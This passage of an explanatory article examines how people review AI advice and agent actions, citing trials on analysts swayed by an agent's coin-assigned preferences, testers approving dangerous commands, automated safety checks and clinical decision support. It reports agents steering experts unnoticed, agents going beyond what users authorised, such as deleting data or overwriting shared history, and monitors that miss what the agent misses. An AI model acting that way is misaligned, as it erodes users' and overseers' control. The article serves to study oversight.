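The main registered measure was the difference between the two groups that the coin created:

effect = P(analyst picks A | agent favours A) − P(analyst picks A | agent favours B).

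Analysts who follow the agent 86% of the time will pick A in 86% of cases when the agent favours A and in 14% when it favours B, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The same difference would appear if the coin flip that set the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions and the analysts made the other 28% themselves, matching the coin in half of those by chance.

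The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. When the agent favoured a roll-out, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate this effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's view had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

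This is less reassuring than it looks because each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. By the time an analyst reached the recommendation, the estimate had mostly determined it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether each analyst would recommend a roll-out or a discontinuation. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

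The engineer could lose control of her decision in the same way. Suppose the AI measures slowness as the average wait across every search on the site, most of which are already quick. The larger server then looks best because it speeds up everything a little. If the AI instead measures the wait for searches of past orders, the index looks best by a wide margin. She may study the final ranking carefully and never notice that it depends on a choice of measure.

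### What the analysts remembered

After the task, a questionnaire asked the analysts to explain each of their choices. They could not look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. On a confidence scale from 0 to 100, those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71 and the rest averaged 73.

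Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, although the 15% figure alone is weak evidence that anyone was deceiving themselves. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who learn a good argument from a textbook don't usually cite the textbook when they use it. The confidence scores are more worrying, because an employer could not have used them to find the analysts who had gone along with everything.

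The trial cannot show whether the agent persuaded the participants or they just went along. If both options are reasonable and the agent has offered to write the code for one of them, accepting takes less effort than refusing. The cooperative was also fictional, so a careless choice would harm nobody. Because the agent did the work as well as giving the advice, the result may not fully apply to a proposal-only system, where the engineer has to carry out whichever plan she picks.

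KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, lists further limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the recommendation.

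Analysts' research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The sample was small, so this result rules out only a large difference between novices and veterans.

An agent that hasn't been told to take a side still favours certain options, and they are the same ones for every customer. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned view, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If twenty teams analyse the advisory service with the same model, they may all reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

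Working without AI is not an obvious solution. Of another 11 analysts who chose to do the task alone, six (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). Those working alone took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those using the agent. The comparison is rough because the 11 selected themselves, but the gap is large. The agent apparently prevented many plain mistakes, but it also settled most of the questions that had no right answer.

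### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if nobody argues for any of the options, a reviewer who scores each one and takes the highest is more likely to have overrated the winner than any of the others. Her scores will contain some error, and overrating an option helps it to win.

To see how much this matters, imagine that all the options are equally good and that each score equals the true value plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. With n options, the winner's average error is

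∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. The formula takes each of the n options in turn, supposes that its error is x, and requires the other n − 1 errors to be smaller. The result is about 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100.

Suppose an engineer scores plans out of 100 with a typical error of 10 points, and every plan is really worth 60. On average, her highest score will be about 68 if she reviews three plans, 75 if she reviews ten, and 85 if she reviews a hundred. With more options, she becomes much more enthusiastic about the plan she ranks first, even though it is no better than the others.

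Real options differ in quality, and searching then does some good. Let the true values also follow a bell curve, with variance τ², independent of the errors. Measuring everything from the average option, the best estimate of an option's true value is

τ² / (τ² + 1) × its score.

If the true values vary as much as the errors do, τ² is 1 and she should believe half of what the score suggests.

| Number of options | Equal options: winner's overrating | Differing options (τ² = 1): winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's overrating |
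|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Searching more plans now finds her a better one, but she also overrates it by more. If τ² rises to 9, so that plans differ by much more than her errors, the plan she rates highest of ten is worth 4.38 on average, and she overrates it by only 0.49.

The fraction τ² / (τ² + 1) is also the correlation we would expect between two independent ratings of the same options. It is probably not close to 1 for the open-ended work people now give to AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found that scientists' opinions of the same early-stage research idea change over time, although most idea-generating systems treat those opinions as a fixed gold standard.

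A second, independent rating of the winning option helps because it wasn't used to select that option. It helps much less if the second rater makes the same mistakes as the first. A system trained on human ratings may well share its reviewer's mistakes, and it may also do most of the selecting before she sees anything. If it writes 100 plans and shows her the three it scores highest, she chooses among them without realizing that the system has already rejected 97.

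The bell curve is also optimistic, because it rules out plans that look excellent but are disastrous. Suppose one plan in 100 is a trap that always looks best but is worth −5, while the other 99 behave as in the table with τ² = 1. The chance of at least one trap is 3% among 3 plans, 10% among 10 and 63% among 100. The chosen plan is then worth 0.43 on average with 3 options, 0.51 with 10 and about −2.5 with 100. Adding options helps slightly at first, then hurts as a trap becomes more likely to be among them. The engineer can avoid this by testing the winner on a copy of the database, which shows what the plan actually does.

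### Battle plans in eight seconds

In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software proposes courses of action and military staff decide what to do with them. The task in the second experiment, in 2025, was to plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute.

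Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor for the weather. He expected people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future, but thought developers could lower the error rate with more than the two weeks this experiment allowed.

The Air Force's own account was more positive. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times more options. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes the contrast with the general's caution. Both accounts can be true if human staff also produce many plans that don't work.

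Henley adds that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At those rates, a batch of 300 would contain 90 bad plans before the change and fewer than 30 after it. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to read the batch, while people can solve the problem themselves in 15 minutes. A person or a program therefore has to pick out a few plans, and one that ignores the weather may well look quicker and simpler than one that allows for it.

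A third experiment went better. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best AI system's plans were workable, compared with 48% of those made by people. The AI took less than a minute, and people took around 19 minutes. The project's director said that his team saw no hallucinations (Breaking Defense, 2026). Comparing the best of several systems with typical human performance probably overstates the AI's lead a little, for the same reason that the best-scoring plan tends to do worse than its score, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation. At 97%, a commander who looks at ten plans will on average find fewer than one that doesn't work, so her problem becomes choosing among plans that do.

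### Sets that usually contain the right answer

One way to limit the system's influence is to have it return a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The usual method is conformal prediction. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions could return a set of possible diagnoses from a fixed list of conditions.

1. The developers collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
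2. They give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and find the 90th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the tool shows every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

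If X is the patient's image, Y the true diagnosis and C(X) the set on the screen, then

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce long, unhelpful sets.

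The guarantee holds on average across patients, so a tool could include the right answer 95% of the time for common conditions and 50% of the time for rare ones, and still meet the 90% target. The guarantee no longer holds if the clinic starts to see a different kind of patient.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez use prediction sets more strictly, requiring the expert to choose from the set. They then look for the error rate α that makes the expert right most often, which need not be the smallest. Suppose long sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and doctors pick it 80% of the time when it is there. The doctors are then right in 76% of cases. If shorter sets contain the right answer 85% of the time, but doctors pick it 92% of the time when it is there, they are right in 78% of cases.

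Finding the best α by trial and error would normally take many experiments. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce this work by assuming that an expert who picks the right answer from a long set would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. Each answer then gives information about several values of α. No experiment can confirm the assumption directly, because that would require observing the same person's choice from two different sets on the same occasion. Their algorithms still performed well in a study with human participants, and in a separate analysis their performance declined only gradually as violations became more common.

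The study also found that people who had to choose from the prediction set were more accurate than people who were free to go outside it. The system improved accuracy by restricting their choices, which conflicts with the hope that prediction sets would leave the choice with the expert. If doctors must choose from the set and it omits the right diagnosis, they cannot enter it.

The engineer can't get this guarantee for her three plans. Database repairs don't come from a fixed list with one correct entry, and she has no file of 99 similar cases with known answers. The method suits diagnosis and classification much better than open-ended planning.

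### Evidence without a recommendation

Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller described an alternative he calls evaluative AI, in which the person proposes the options and the system gives the evidence for and against each without recommending any. For the deletion plan, the engineer would see how much faster searches would become, alongside the tax rules and the missing backup.

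*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for images of skin lesions. It picks out features that a person can recognise and calculates how strongly each one supports or counts against a diagnosis. The calculation uses a quantity called the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e is

ln( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ).

Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions (invented figures). Seeing one gives a weight of ln(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of melanoma. Not seeing one gives a weight of ln(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.7, which counts against melanoma.

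The best direct evidence comes from Le, Miller and colleagues (2024). *Towards the New XAI* reports experiments with human participants that compared a tool based on weights of evidence, one that recommended an answer, and one that gave an explanation but no recommendation. Participants who used the weights of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than either of the other groups. They were also slightly more likely than the group with recommendations to reject the AI when it was right. Overall, the results support Miller's idea, but Miller co-wrote the paper, and the idea needs independent tests.

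The method takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. It suggests evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions where someone is accountable and has time to explore. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. For example, a bank that screens a million card payments a day can't ask its staff to weigh the evidence on each one.

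Leaving out the recommendation also doesn't make the system neutral. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up, so a reader can total them and pick the highest, which is in effect the system's recommendation. The system also chooses which evidence to show, so Yudkowsky's objection to a tool's summaries applies here too. Having the engineer name the options herself at least prevents the software from leaving out the index, if she has thought of it.

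### Asking for the person's view first

In 77% of the decisions in the judgement-calls trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion offered, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An easy remedy would be for the software to wait to give its view until the person has written down their own.

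The trial did not test this remedy, but in 38 cases the analyst happened to state a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched sides 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of disagreement at 53 percentage points.

These rates give a rough idea of how much stating a view first might help. If the agent disagrees half the time, people who have already stated a view would side with it in 60% of those cases and 94% of the others, or 77% overall. That is lower than 86% but much closer to it than to 50%. A rule requiring everyone to state a view first might help even less, since people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who give one because a form requires it.

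One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material, then wrote a detailed plan and gave it to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the plan's decisions. According to 新智元, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

A coin flip determined which arguments the analyst heard. They may have been good arguments, and advice is meant to give people good reasons to change their minds, but the same agent would have defended her original plan with equal skill if the coin had landed the other way. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore suggest that agents could ask for the person's view first and also make the strongest case for every option. The analyst would then have read the best defence of her own plan alongside the case for changing it.

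## What human reviewers catch and miss

The analysts in the judgement-calls trial chose between options that an expert could defend. Reviewers also have the simpler job of stopping plainly dangerous actions. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how well people do this when permission prompts keep interrupting their work.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

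The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

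Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout. Fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the late group may include more people who reached 50 prompts because they had been clicking quickly from the start.

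Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers also risked nothing of their own. Someone who thinks she is working on a disposable machine may reasonably approve a command she would refuse on her employer's database, so 13.6% probably understates what a careful engineer would catch at work. But real engineers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

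A reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so how often a reviewer stops harmless work also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, reports that the version of the check in use then wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. So the high catch rate doesn't seem to come from blocking nearly everything.

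People can also stop a determined agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test the institute ran in July 2026, in which a human reviewer refused an agent's malicious contribution to a software project.

### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove that they are careless, because careful users would approve the same share if 3% of the proposed actions were bad. Their settings are better evidence of how carefully they review. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have turned off the permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

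The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate at which they reject single actions.

Plans are easier to judge than individual commands because they describe what the agent is trying to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session.

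Plans also come less often, which probably matters. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time.

Or the plans may be worse than the commands. A plan for the slow database contains a dozen choices, and the engineer may dislike any of them. By the time the agent asks to run a command, she has often approved the plan it belongs to, after rejecting the worst ideas. She can also send a plan back with one sentence, and may do so just because she prefers the other server. The 39% therefore includes many rejections over preference, and it doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans.

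Anthropic's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could, by showing some users a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a permission prompt.

A survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives some support to the first explanation. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Many people who click through prompts can therefore review carefully, and do so elsewhere in the same job. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and also see more prompts. The developers reported their own habits and may have overstated how carefully they review code.

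### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database corresponds to severity 7. Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

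This comparison is much weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode. An engineer may switch to manual approval because she is about to work on the live database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if her review prevented some of it.

The flagging can distort the comparison too. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,600 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. This could plausibly happen, since agents run for longer in auto mode and so have more time to do something that looks alarming. (The percentages also say nothing about how common such harm is overall, because most sessions are never flagged.)

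### Why reviewers stop noticing

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the more a machine can do, the less its operators practise the work or follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. An engineer who has left database work to an agent for two years may no longer see at a glance that a date is wrong. She also hasn't read the logs that led the agent to its command, so she would have to reconstruct the situation before she could judge the command.

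Researchers who study automation distinguish between complacency, which is relying on automated advice, and automation bias, which is adopting it without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both to how people divide their limited attention.

Approving a prompt without reading it can be sensible. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes ten seconds. An engineer would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command she encountered. If the typical accident takes a day to repair, she saves time by approving them all unread. But some accidents can't be repaired, and the prompts for those may look just like the rest.

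Medicine has the best experiments on what happens when AI advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
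|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. Part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping readers rather than bad ones hurting them.

Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other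 half after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

How much harm this does in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. Pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 observations, and improvements outnumbered losses. The mammogram experiment used wrong suggestions in 30% of its later cases, a rate that is useful for studying the bias but far too high for estimating how much harm the bias does in a good clinic.

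Time pressure seems to make reviewers' mistakes worse but not more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but hurried experts' final estimates were further from the truth.

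People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. This fits the contrast between a readable plan and an opaque command. It is also discouraging for using AI on problems people can't solve themselves, where advice is most valuable and hardest to check.

In one recent trial, a chatbot prepared patients' referrals to specialists, and researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes which physicians had received its help. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that the notes were almost indistinguishable, with no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a wrong diagnosis, because the researchers didn't plant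 any.

### When poor review becomes training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's users are badly placed to oversee it because they want the job finished, and approving is the quickest way to finish it. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than users can read them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes shortcuts people take in response, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

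Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review may affect later systems through training. Developers judge their systems by approvals, complaints and completed tasks, and may also train on this data. Training on ratings can already reward persuasive plans, and tired users would make this worse by approving anything with a confident summary. The next system's plans would then be easier to skim, so users would read them even less carefully.

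The loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it in a deployed agent. They also discuss three opposing views.

Some argue that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn. Wu and colleagues cite some evidence of adaptation from records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have replaced an ineffective habit of approving each action with an effective one of interrupting when needed. Some of the evidence against adaptation is indirect. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in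 people writing essays with a chatbot, but did not test whether they could catch an agent's mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation works only if somebody reads it, and that it can be wrong or make a bad suggestion more convincing. They also want employers to change the job, with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving proposals. These changes seem right for jobs with long shifts of approving. Still, some improvements to the tools look easy and worthwhile. The engineer would find it much easier to judge a prompt that said "permanently deletes 1.2 million orders" than one that shows only the command.

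The last view is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can't fix the problem if they have stopped paying attention. Someone also has to review a system to establish that it is aligned well enough to leave alone.

### A second opinion in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, AI reviews the clinicians' work instead of clinicians reviewing the AI's. Clinicians make their own notes and decisions, and a system called AI Consult checks them in the background. It shows green for no concern and yellow for a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she still makes the decision.

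Penda adopted this design after disappointing results with an earlier version, which gave advice only when clinicians requested it. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Advice that appeared only as a patient left for the pharmacy was also hard to act on, because the clinician had usually explained the treatment already and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to relax the rule for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, because people learn to ignore alerts when they see too many.

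Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That amounts to one visit without a diagnostic error for about every 18 visits that would otherwise have contained one or not. Over the study, the share of visits in which the clinician's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. The clinicians were apparently learning from the warnings, which is the opposite of the skill loss that Bainbridge's argument predicts. They were still doing the work themselves, so they kept practising it. (Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.)

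In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in the same network from April to July 2025. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that was not significant.

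The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible, but the trial did not establish it. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

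Reviewers in the trial also made the opposite mistake of not following good advice. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Training these clinicians to be more sceptical, to guard against automation bias, would probably have made their decisions worse.

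One of them, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She could easily test the advice because she already had a stethoscope and knew what the sound meant.

### When a person plus AI beats either alone

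*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. The paper reports differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

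Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews was 73% for the AI, 55% for people and 69% for people using the AI. With the same setup, accuracy at identifying birds was 73% for the AI, 81% for people and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

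A little arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c − a × f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she raises accuracy to 78.5%. If it is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 92.3%, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

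However, average accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If letting a destructive command through is a hundred times worse than refusing a harmless one, the second reviewer is well worth having.

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Studies in which people and AI handled different parts of the work tended to report better results. So did studies in which the AI explained itself, at least compared with people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect of explanations. These are associations across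 very different experiments, so they don't show that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement.

Trials with physicians have had broadly similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both arrangements produced better results than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

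### Letting AI do the reviewing

If people miss most of the dangerous commands and an automated check catches most of them, the check should probably read every command. But the check isn't enough by itself. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's study.

Adding an average tester after the check would hardly help. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too.

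The study doesn't show whether the check shares the agent's blind spots, because the researchers supplied the dangerous commands. An agent's own mistakes may be different, since they follow from beliefs that a similar model might find reasonable. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from a false belief that both models hold, such as "orders older than five years are no longer needed". If the check misses all of those and catches 89% of the rest, it catches only about 45% overall.

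Anthropic's earlier engineering post covers 52 real cases, collected by its staff, in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. The check used at the time missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

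Both the agent and the check were versions of Claude. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the check, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the agent can't persuade it that a deletion is safe. This doesn't help if the check would wrongly judge the deletion safe without being persuaded. Using a model from another developer might help, but Vaccaro and colleagues, who had a second model family audit their automated analysis, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

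Even a very good automated check needs standards to apply, and in Claude Code users can specify which systems it should treat as trusted, which kinds of action it should block, and which exceptions it should allow. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it acknowledges in its engineering post that the check may be worse than manual approval for someone who actually reads every prompt.

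This suggests combining plan approval with escalation, so that the check screens every command and the engineer reads only the plan and any step she can't reverse. A warning that appears twice a week is easier to take seriously than one that appears every few minutes. Developers want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half wanted limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions.

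The engineer also knows things that neither model can find in the code. A check can detect that a command deletes five-year-old orders and that she never asked for this, but it can't determine whether the shop still needs those orders unless someone has given it the tax office's record-keeping requirements.

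## Measuring whether a proposal can be reviewed

Reviewability is how reliably and how quickly a given reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones before execution. It depends on the proposal, the reviewer and the time allowed. An engineer who knows the tax rules and has five minutes can easily judge a command that deletes orders from before December 2021, but a new colleague with five seconds probably can't.

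*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes two ways a review can fail. The cues that would reveal a problem may be missing, hidden or late, or the reviewer may not notice them. If the screen doesn't show that the shop has no backup, training the engineer to read more carefully won't help much.

### Why approval rates measure something else

An approve button shows only that a person could step in. Zhu and Cai consider it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

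Approval rates are not much better. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, H the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects, and F the share of good ones she rejects. Then

approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − F) + b × (1 − H).

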